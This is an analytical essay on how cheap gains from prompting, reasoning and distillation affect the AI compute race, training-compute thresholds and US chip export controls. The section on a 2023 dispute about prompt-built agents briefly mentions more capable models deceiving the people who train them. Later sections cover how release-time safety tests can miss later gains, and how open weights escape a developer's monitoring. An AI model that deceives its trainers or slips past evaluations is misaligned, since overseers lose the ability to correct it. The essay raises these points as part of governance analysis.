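The cost of the best available result is the amount of inference it takes multiplied by the price per unit. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, if the price falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times what the old one did. Repeating the old result now costs a tenth of what it did before.

Suppose that the price of any fixed result falls sevenfold each year and the cost of the best result rises fivefold, both within the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues found. If the best result costs $1 today, three users with different needs would pay:

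| User | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants today's result | $1 | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Always wants the best result | $1 | $5 | $25 |
| Always wants last year's best result | $0.03 | $0.14 | $0.71 |

The third user, who stays a year behind the frontier, pays 1/35 of what the second pays, but the bill still grows fivefold each year. Only the first user, whose needs don't change, sees the falling costs that Epoch AI describes.

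Spending suggests that many buyers' needs are growing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from Silicon Data. We can't tell from that total how much of the growth came from longer answers and how much from new users or tasks.

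## Do cheap gains weaken the case for a race in computing power?

Cheap gains reduce the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. But having more computing power than a rival can still be just as big an advantage, because both can usually adopt the same technique.

The case for racing has three premises:

1. The capability of an AI system depends mainly on the computing power behind it.
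2. Rivals will acquire that computing power whatever one does.
3. Falling behind them is costly.

If all three are true, a company or state has good reason to hold at least as many chips as its rivals. Cheap gains mainly affect the link between computing power and capability. They have little effect on what rivals plan to do or how harmful it would be to fall behind.

People who link computing power to capability may mean that a given ability takes a certain amount of computing, or that whoever has the most computing power will have the most capable systems. To see the difference, suppose that company A has ten times as much computing power as company B, and that someone invents a prompt with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 9. Multiplying each company's computing power by its gain gives a rough measure of its effective compute.

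| Who uses the prompt | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10 | 10× |
| Only B | 100 | 90 | 1.1× |
| Both | 900 | 90 | 10× |
| Both, but B's smaller models gain only 2× | 900 | 20 | 45× |

The prompt closes the gap only while B has it and A doesn't. Once both use it, A's lead is tenfold again, but B can now do nearly everything that A could do before. How much this matters depends on each competitor's goal. A state that needs a system good enough to find flaws in its own software can get one with fewer chips, but a company that loses customers to whichever rival has the best model still has to keep up.

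### Skill in place of chips

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and well-known critic of the belief that bigger is better, led a research lab at the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that better data and methods increasingly make up for less computing power. She pointed out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard, the best scores rose from an average of 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. Hooker credits this improvement to cleaner training text and to techniques that add little or no training compute, including chain of thought, tools and training on the output of larger models.

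However, a model with fewer parameters doesn't always take less compute to train. Epoch AI points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that when developers train small models on more text to save on running costs, training compute can grow while model size stays the same. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B had about 3.5 trillion. Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama therefore beat Falcon with about a fifth of the training compute, a large saving but much smaller than the difference in size suggests.

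Hooker also acknowledges that many of these techniques use more computing each time someone runs the model. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, a later essay, she expects future progress to come partly from inference compute, which also requires chips. Some other sources she names, such as better ways for people to work with models, need few chips. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the essay, adds that developers now connect models to tools such as Python interpreters, which run on ordinary processors.

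She also argues that returns fall as models grow. Even small models learn the common patterns in the training text, so most of the improvement in larger models comes on rare ones. The extra computing therefore goes into learning a small part of the data very inefficiently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the established trends predict technical measures of performance, which may not translate into value for users. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvement was in line with the trends.

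### Do the followers catch up?

If returns to computing power keep falling, developers with little of it might eventually come close to the leaders. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will happen even if the leaders' computing power grows exponentially faster. The paper's model covers systems that learn to predict the next token in a fixed kind of text.

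Suppose, for example, that a leader and a follower start level, and that every tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the error that training can still remove. The leader makes two tenfold increases for each one the follower makes. The last column instead shows the length of task that a system can complete, assuming this length doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Growth in compute: follower, leader | Remaining error: follower, leader | Gap in error | Leader's tasks compared with follower's |
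|---|---|---|---|
| 10×, 100× | 70.0%, 49.0% | 21.0 points | 2× as long |
| 100×, 10,000× | 49.0%, 24.0% | 25.0 points | 4× as long |
| 10⁴×, 10⁸× | 24.0%, 5.8% | 18.2 points | 16× as long |
| 10⁶×, 10¹²× | 11.8%, 1.4% | 10.4 points | 64× as long |

The gap in error eventually shrinks because error can't fall below zero, but task length has no ceiling, so the gap there keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) examines how the result depends on the measure chosen. It also questions whether the leaders can keep extending their lead in computing power, since their revenue would have to grow fast enough to pay for it. If that lead grew much more slowly, the conclusions could change, especially for measures without a ceiling.

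Even on the measure that favours the follower, catching up takes a long time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. If the leader's compute in the example grew at that rate, the gap in error would widen for about six years and would still be 18 points after 13 years. This is little reassurance to anyone worried about who will be ahead in the next few years.

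### The same technique on more chips

Wei and colleagues' results with PaLM resemble the last row of the first table. The reasoning prompt did not improve the smallest model's score on GSM8K, but it added 39 points to the largest model's. A developer that could afford only the small model would have gained nothing from the technique.

For a time, chain-of-thought prompting favored those who already had large models, but this kind of advantage may not last. By 2026, Mirzaei got 72% on GSM8K from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one chain of thought, because developers had learned to train small models much better.

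Efficiency gains can also make further growth affordable. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) distinguishes the amount of computing an improvement takes from what that computing costs. If the next improvement needs ten times as many operations, efficiency must double about 3.3 times to keep the bill constant. Without such gains, diminishing returns would soon make each improvement too expensive.

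Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that efficiency gains usually lead companies to "spend more, not less, on training models", because a smarter model is so valuable (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Anthropic sells such models, so he has an interest in this view, but he also knows first-hand how companies make these decisions.

GPT-5 is a partial exception. The newsletter Transformer reports that companies at the time didn't have enough computing power both to scale up pre-training and to run their models and experiments. OpenAI therefore released a better reasoning model with less pre-training than its predecessor, rather than wait perhaps another year for a larger one. Reasoning did replace pre-training in that model, but only because chips were scarce, and companies responded by buying more of them.

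### Innovations that pay only at scale

Some technical improvements help only when a developer has a lot of computing power. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, wrote in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter that his team had sorted improvements in model design into those that help at any scale and those that help little, or even hurt, in small models.

The researchers tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and measured how much compute each saved in reaching the same error on a set of web text. Three that help at any scale had a combined CEG of about 3.5. The researchers took estimates of 10 to 50 or more from earlier papers for the improvements that need scale, above all the transformer. Josephson thinks the improvements that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far, and concludes that hardware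 and better methods complement each other.

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. A test at one small size can show that an innovation doesn't help at that size, but not that it helps at a larger one. Josephson notes this limit, and adds that the team didn't study chain of thought, repeated sampling or training after pre-training. The experiment therefore doesn't cover most of the cheap gains in dispute.

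*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated gains in pre-training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. These were the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The 88% is a share of the logarithm of the gain, so if the total gain were 10,000-fold, these two changes would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else for a factor of about 3. The paper's estimates involve extrapolation from smaller experiments.

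If most of the gain depends on scale, a company that reads the same papers as its rivals but has fewer chips will benefit less from those papers. It is less clear whether a company also needs many chips to discover such innovations. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of compute-equivalent gains, objects that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the scale of the largest models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, more than most independent researchers can get.

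### More use at lower prices

When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it. Economists call this a rebound, and it can be large enough to increase total use of a resource. Suppose a technique cuts the computing needed per task by a factor of g, prices fall by the same factor, and the number of tasks grows by a factor of g^ε. The exponent ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Total computing then changes by a factor of g^(ε−1).

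With a tenfold saving (g = 10) and an elasticity of 0.5, people run about three times as many tasks and total computing falls by 68%. With an elasticity of 1, total computing stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, people run about 32 times as many tasks and total computing roughly triples. Such a saving therefore increases demand for chips through lower prices only if the elasticity is above 1. A reasoning prompt can also increase demand without any rebound, because it makes each answer longer.

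Demand is growing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the company's models processed almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to ynet's report on Google's results, *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month, less than half the total he gave in May, so it presumably covers only part of Google's traffic. Revenue from Google's cloud business doubled over the same year. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large US companies, in which 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned to cut them.

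These figures are consistent with an elasticity above 1, but they don't measure it, because models also became much more capable during this period and buyers might have spent more even if prices hadn't changed. Measuring the rebound would require comparing similar buyers who faced different prices for the same quality.

A rebound also doesn't show who will win. If lower prices double the demand for every company's models, chips become more valuable to all of them, but the company with the most chips doesn't necessarily increase its technical lead. Computing power can therefore become more valuable while having less influence on who wins.

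### A dispute about agents built from prompts

In 2023, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether it was safe to improve language-model agents, programs such as AutoGPT that carry out long tasks through a series of prompts. The dispute depended partly on whether developers would use cheap gains in place of training.

One researcher argued that better agents might be good for safety. Such agents break their work into steps that people can read, which makes it easier to see what they are doing and intervene. If agents work well, developers can also reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models, which are less likely to deceive the people who train them.

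The same researcher also noted that companies were putting billions of dollars into larger models. If they were putting only millions into agents, a lot of unused capability might build up, and a small investment later could release it suddenly. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements and slow later progress. The researcher guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day in 2023, they would slow it by half a day later. Time gained later might be worth at least twice as much, because people would understand the danger better and do more about it. If it were worth exactly twice as much, the gain and the loss would cancel out, so the researcher was unsure whether the acceleration was good or bad. The researcher guessed that progress on more or better chips, by contrast, would speed up later progress as well.

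A critic replied that agents built this way barely worked and that developers wouldn't stick with them. The critic expected companies to train models end to end instead, rewarding them for success on complicated tasks and letting training determine how they did them. These models would be hard to inspect, and the safety advantage of readable steps would disappear. The first researcher expected this kind of training to make only a small difference, and offered to bet that the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning would keep growing.

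Developers turned to this kind of training, as the critic predicted, and reinforcement learning brought substantial gains. But written reasoning also became more important, as the first researcher expected, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that scaffolds still matter.

The argument about unused capability also looks partly right. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the first reasoning models improved a great deal on some tests with little extra training, as would be expected if models had abilities that could be released by methods that use little computing power. Nobody can observe whether using up those abilities early slowed later progress, because that would require seeing what would have happened otherwise.

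Developers kept buying chips after reasoning prompts improved their models' answers. They built step-by-step reasoning into the models, increased the amount of reinforcement learning, and sold longer answers to more people, which turned a prompting technique into a new use for computing power.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model based on V3, in January 2025. Many people took V3's reported training cost of about $5.6 million as evidence that advanced AI no longer needed vast numbers of chips. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 17%, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion.

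The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost by multiplying the hours that its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

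According to the report, the $5.6 million total covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the training that turned V3 into R1, and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and a company must own or rent a cluster like that to do the same training.

A figure for pre-training alone leaves out the work around the main run, which can be considerable. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an openly documented model, says its developers had to run several experiments to find good settings for reinforcement learning, because theory gives less guidance there than in pre-training. Repeated testing between stages used more chip time, and faults in the cluster stretched some jobs over several days.

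Even so, DeepSeek's saving was real. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the preprint by Josephson's team, compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, and would cost about $62 million at the same hourly price. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, as Lifland guessed for the Qwen models, it would have improved only 1.8-fold in the five months between the two releases. DeepSeek therefore seems to have done much better than the trend, although this is only one comparison and Meta's design may have been unusually expensive.

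The saving fits the known relationship between model size, amount of training text and computing. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so each token takes much less computing than in Llama, which uses all 405 billion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from standard formulas that training a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

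Supporters of both views can therefore use DeepSeek as an example. A company with limited access to chips came close to the best models through skill, which counts against the idea that the company with the most chips always wins. But Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, so they would have helped a company with only a few chips less. DeepSeek's chief executive also thought that chips still mattered. He said that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem.

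Demand for AI grew and companies wanted better models, so cheaper models did not necessarily mean fewer chips. Investors who sold Nvidia shares seem to have assumed that fewer would be needed.

### What the investment figures show

The largest US cloud companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta, which mostly builds data centres for its own products. Their capital expenditure, which pays for chips and buildings among other things, has grown quickly since DeepSeek's release:

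| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | over $400 billion | Actual |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | Companies' forecasts in October 2026 |
| 2027 | $1.04 trillion | Average of analysts' forecasts |

The 2026 range comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular tally of these companies' results, which also implies the 2024 figure. The 2027 forecast comes from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported by 金融界 in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

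Meta's plans show that cheap gains and heavy spending can go together. Fitzgerald quotes the company as expecting to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion.

The market crash of January 2025 was therefore a poor guide to spending, but rising spending doesn't prove that computing power is decisive, because it reflects what companies expect from their chips, and they could be wrong. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. By late 2026, investors who had once feared that AI would need too few chips were worried that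 companies were buying too many.

PYMNTS Intelligence reports that 52% of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one of the big AI investors to announce a spending cut within six months. Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. A peak or pause wouldn't prove that computing power has become unimportant, because companies could have run out of money or willing lenders.

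Much of the spending also has little to do with having the best model. Amazon, the biggest spender of the four, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, $51.1 billion of it on its cloud business, which rents computing power to others. A company can earn a good return by serving customers with models that are no better than its rivals'.

Spending will also rise if each company buys chips because it expects the others to, even if the chips give nobody a lead. To keep buying, executives only have to believe that computing power might be decisive and that falling behind would be worse than wasting money. The spending figures are therefore better evidence that companies believe this than that it is true.

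Comparing systems that differ mainly in computing power gives more direct evidence. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models nearly fit this description, and the one trained with more compute generally did better. A comparison of rival companies would also have to account for differences in skill, data and access to each other's methods, which spending totals don't measure.

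## Can limits on computing power contain cheap gains?

Limits on computing power can only partly contain cheap gains. A law that applies above a threshold of training compute doesn't account for improvements people make to a finished model, and restricting chip sales doesn't stop engineers from getting more out of the chips they have. But the most capable models still take a lot of computing to train, and giving long answers to millions of people takes many chips, so both kinds of limit still have some effect.

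### Thresholds and export controls

Some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must meet additional requirements. California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and another based on the company's revenue. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that such thresholds are appealing because regulators can concentrate on a handful of powerful or poorly understood systems and leave most models alone.

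The US government set two thresholds at 10²⁶ and later dropped both. President Biden ordered companies to report on models above that level, and President Trump rescinded the order. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export unpublished weights of models above the threshold, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

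Export controls restrict the chips themselves. Since October 2022 the US has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China.

### What a test at release can miss

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. The techniques in their survey typically needed less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and some needed less than 0.01%, which for GPT-4 would be less than $5,000. Far more people can therefore improve such a model than can build one, and a regulator who looks for large training runs won't notice these improvements.

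Safety tests have a similar gap because they can show what a model does with the techniques available at release, but someone may find a better technique a month later. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators use the best available techniques and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

They also propose a safety buffer, so that protective measures, such as restricting access, begin below the dangerous level of ability. Their example is a 2023 policy from Anthropic, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the model as having reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, so it could already be useful to someone who can recognise a correct result.

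It is hard to say how large the buffer should be. Lifland and colleagues estimated in their forecast that combined gains grow by a factor of 4 to 40 a year, though they came to distrust the measure behind that estimate. On those figures, a buffer meant to last two years would have to allow for a gain of 16 to 1,600 times.

Davidson and colleagues note that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model and step in when something looks risky. A company can do this while the model runs on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run and modify a private copy that the company can't monitor, so it has to rely more on the buffer.

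### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold. Someone then fine-tunes it with another 1% of that compute. The total is 9.09 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold, but the technique has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 on mathematics problems with several steps. Its effect on other tasks might look like this:

| Kind of task | CEG | Training compute a plain model would need |
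|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with several steps | 10 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Science questions | 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Recalling facts | 1 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

This is not the same as training a model with ten times the compute. The larger model would usually be better at all three kinds of task, and at many that nobody tested. It could also use the technique itself. If the gain were the same at the larger size, its performance in mathematics would match that of a plain model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. And if the technique works by making answers longer, the smaller model needs the extra computing every time it answers.

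These differences are less reassuring when the improved task is the dangerous one. If a small model finds software flaws as well as a much larger one does, its weaker knowledge of unrelated subjects, such as history, does little to protect the victims of an attack.

### If the extra computing goes into answers

Ord's report is about a broader source of gains, developers' growing use of inference compute to improve results. He argues that the consequences depend on what they use it for, and first considers the case where most of it goes to answering users.

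If a new model needs more computing per task, fewer copies of it can run at once. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run copies of it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that there could be millions. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, a company that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. The first systems to match people at a job might also cost more than employing people, so governments and safety researchers could study them before they had much effect on the economy.

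That delay might be short. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cancel out a hundredfold increase in two to three years.

Open weights would also do somewhat less good and less harm, because a free copy of a model isn't worth much to people who can't afford to run it. The same is true of a stolen copy. Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons. They can afford a lot of computing for each question, so more models become useful to them.

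The same exception matters for training thresholds. Ord describes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. By the earlier rule of thumb for efficient training, the smaller model would have about 83 billion parameters. If its ordinary answers are 1,000 tokens long, the extended ones are 10 million tokens long and take about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. At $1.20 per million tokens, each extended answer costs $12.

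A thousand of these answers would cost $12,000 and take about 0.2% of the compute used to train the small model. About 600 million answers would take as much compute as training the large model, and a service with ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 would reach that number in six hours. A company with a mass product therefore has good reason to train the larger model, which puts the company above the threshold, but someone with a few important questions has no such reason.

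Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Long reasoning often stops helping at some point, and models trained with a lot of compute can use it too, so they will probably remain the most capable. He suggests several adjustments:

- Regulators can require tests with realistic amounts of inference compute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already tells developers to take it into account.
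- A law could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them for long reasoning. This would make the rules more complicated.
- Regulators could rely more on what a model can do. The EU's AI Office already has the power to designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but Ord says that SB 53 leaves no room for this approach.

Ord is more pessimistic about tracking hardware. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, but a company can spread the work of answering questions across many sites and suppliers. That makes it harder for a government to follow AI development by watching the biggest data centres. He expects export controls to become less effective for the same reason.

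### If the extra computing goes into training

Developers can also use long reasoning to produce training data. For instance, a reasoning model can write many proofs and programs, and the developer can check them and add the best to the next model's training data. Ord thinks this would mainly let pre-training start growing quickly again, which wouldn't be a great problem for rules based on training compute.

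He is more concerned about iterated distillation and amplification. The developer lets a model reason for a long time to get better answers, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then repeats both steps with the new model. If this works, the developer spends the extra computing power up front, during development, instead of each time the model is used.

Repeatedly training a network on the results of its own search worked for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with an untrained neural network. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made its play much stronger. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and ran the search again with the improved network. Each round used 25,000 games, and by Ord's calculation there were about 1,160 rounds in 40 days. The final system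 was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional player.

Language models may not improve in the same way as Go programs, because Go has clear rules and a clear winner. Ord says the process could stall after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or work only in subjects such as mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had seen no company use it successfully on a language model.

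If a company succeeded, the effects would be very different from those of longer answers. The new model would be cheap to run, so the company could run many copies straight away. Outsiders might also know nothing about it. The computing would count towards the EU threshold, but the Act requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market, and the company could keep it for internal use. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to make companies disclose what their systems can do and their near-term plans for improving them. He also sees a case for regulating companies instead of individual models.

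### MIRI's reply

Ord's example matters for the international agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²² FLOP. It would also prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. If long reasoning could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷, the agreement would allow much more capable AI than the team intends.

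Ruiloba Portilla addresses this worry in his analysis of token use and concludes that thresholds are still useful. He speaks for himself, not for MIRI. His main reasons are that models with more training compute did better at every token budget, and that extra tokens eventually stopped helping.

Ruiloba Portilla largely agrees with Ord on how much extra reasoning makes up for less training. His two figures for a tenfold difference in training were 14 and 25 times as many tokens. Compounded to a thousandfold difference, these become roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many, a range that includes Ord's 10,000. But Ruiloba Portilla objects that scores would probably level off before the smaller model used that many tokens.

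His evidence covers single runs of a benchmark and leaves out repeated sampling with a filter, which can produce much larger gains. Davidson and colleagues describe an example from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. A version with 300 million parameters wrote a million candidate programs for each problem, used the example tests in the problem to discard bad ones, and submitted up to ten. It beat a 9-billion-parameter version that wrote only a thousand candidates, even though training the larger version took about 100 times as much compute. Few tasks come with tests like these, but some dangerous ones may, since a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

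Ruiloba Portilla considers Ord's argument about training harder to dismiss. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the most efficient size for their training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling rapidly. Together, these trends make it cheaper to generate reasoning for the next model to learn from. Public data can't show whether companies are already repeating this process. He recommends watching these trends and adjusting thresholds to leave room for a jump in ability.

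To offset a tenfold gain from reasoning, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The rules would then cover many more models, including some that pose little risk, and would lose some of the simplicity that made a threshold attractive.

### Export controls after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's low reported training cost also started an argument about export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. It adds that overly broad controls cost US companies sales while doing little for American leadership in AI.

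Two policy researchers, Heim and Huang, replied in the newsletter ChinaTalk that it was too early to call the export controls ineffective, since real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) gives details that support their view. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rules, and it already ran a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia chips from before the controls. V3 is therefore better evidence about weak early controls than about strict ones.

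This reply was stronger in January 2025 than it is now, because the later restrictions have had three years to take effect. But those years weren't a clean test, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries for most of that time, and in 2026 the US allowed some sales of a better chip.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that DeepSeek did well with few chips but could have done much more with many, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, generate more data and serve its best models to more people. RAND likewise argues that more computing power lets a company deploy a model at scale sooner, with the speed and quality users want.

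In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen sees some merit in one of the two common conclusions from DeepSeek, that the controls failed to restrain China's AI sector. He rejects the other, that companies can develop and serve high-performance AI without huge numbers of advanced chips.

Cheap gains undermine the controls if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a certain level of AI ability, because reaching that level takes fewer chips each year. They do less damage if the aim is to limit how many experiments, users and AI agents Chinese companies can support, since American companies can use the same techniques on more chips. Brookings's claim that scarcity makes companies more efficient is hard to test. Companies with plenty of chips also work on efficiency, so some of DeepSeek's improvements would probably have come without any controls.

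### Chips that suit long answers

The argument about deployment also affects which chips a government should control. A chip's calculating speed matters most in training, but a chip used to generate long answers also needs fast memory.

The 70-billion-parameter example model, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it from memory to write each token. At a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, this takes about 11 milliseconds. The calculation takes only about 0.05 milliseconds on a chip that performs 2,600 trillion operations a second. A chip with a quarter of the calculating speed and the same memory would therefore write almost as fast for a single user.

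A service can narrow this gap by reading the parameters once for many users. But the chip also has to read each user's cached results for earlier tokens, and this cache grows as the model reasons for longer. If a growing share of AI's ability comes from long reasoning, a control that covers only calculating speed will let through chips that are very useful for that reasoning.

US rules now take both into account. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS will consider licensing a chip for China only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second (BIS, 2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip at the TPP limit can do about 2,600 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which is the figure used in the example.

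### The rules in late 2026

The January rule loosened the controls. BIS used to refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 by default, and it now reviews each application individually. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

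Then the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. The government was holding back chips that Chinese companies wanted, so it evidently thinks a domestic chip industry is worth some lost computing power now. US policy stayed the same. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't expect it to change.

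In the same month, BIS tightened the rules on renting. It had advised that export controls didn't cover a company that only sold computing time, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. Those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil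 and Thailand, with an exception for some US companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so 750 chips of similar speed could train such a model in about five months. If training became four times as efficient each year, as Lifland guessed for the Qwen models, a year later the same number of chips could achieve the same result in less than six weeks.

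The limit is much tighter for a company that wants to serve the public. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even if memory never slowed the chips, the example model could generate only about 320 million tokens a minute, 1% of the traffic that Google reported in October 2026.
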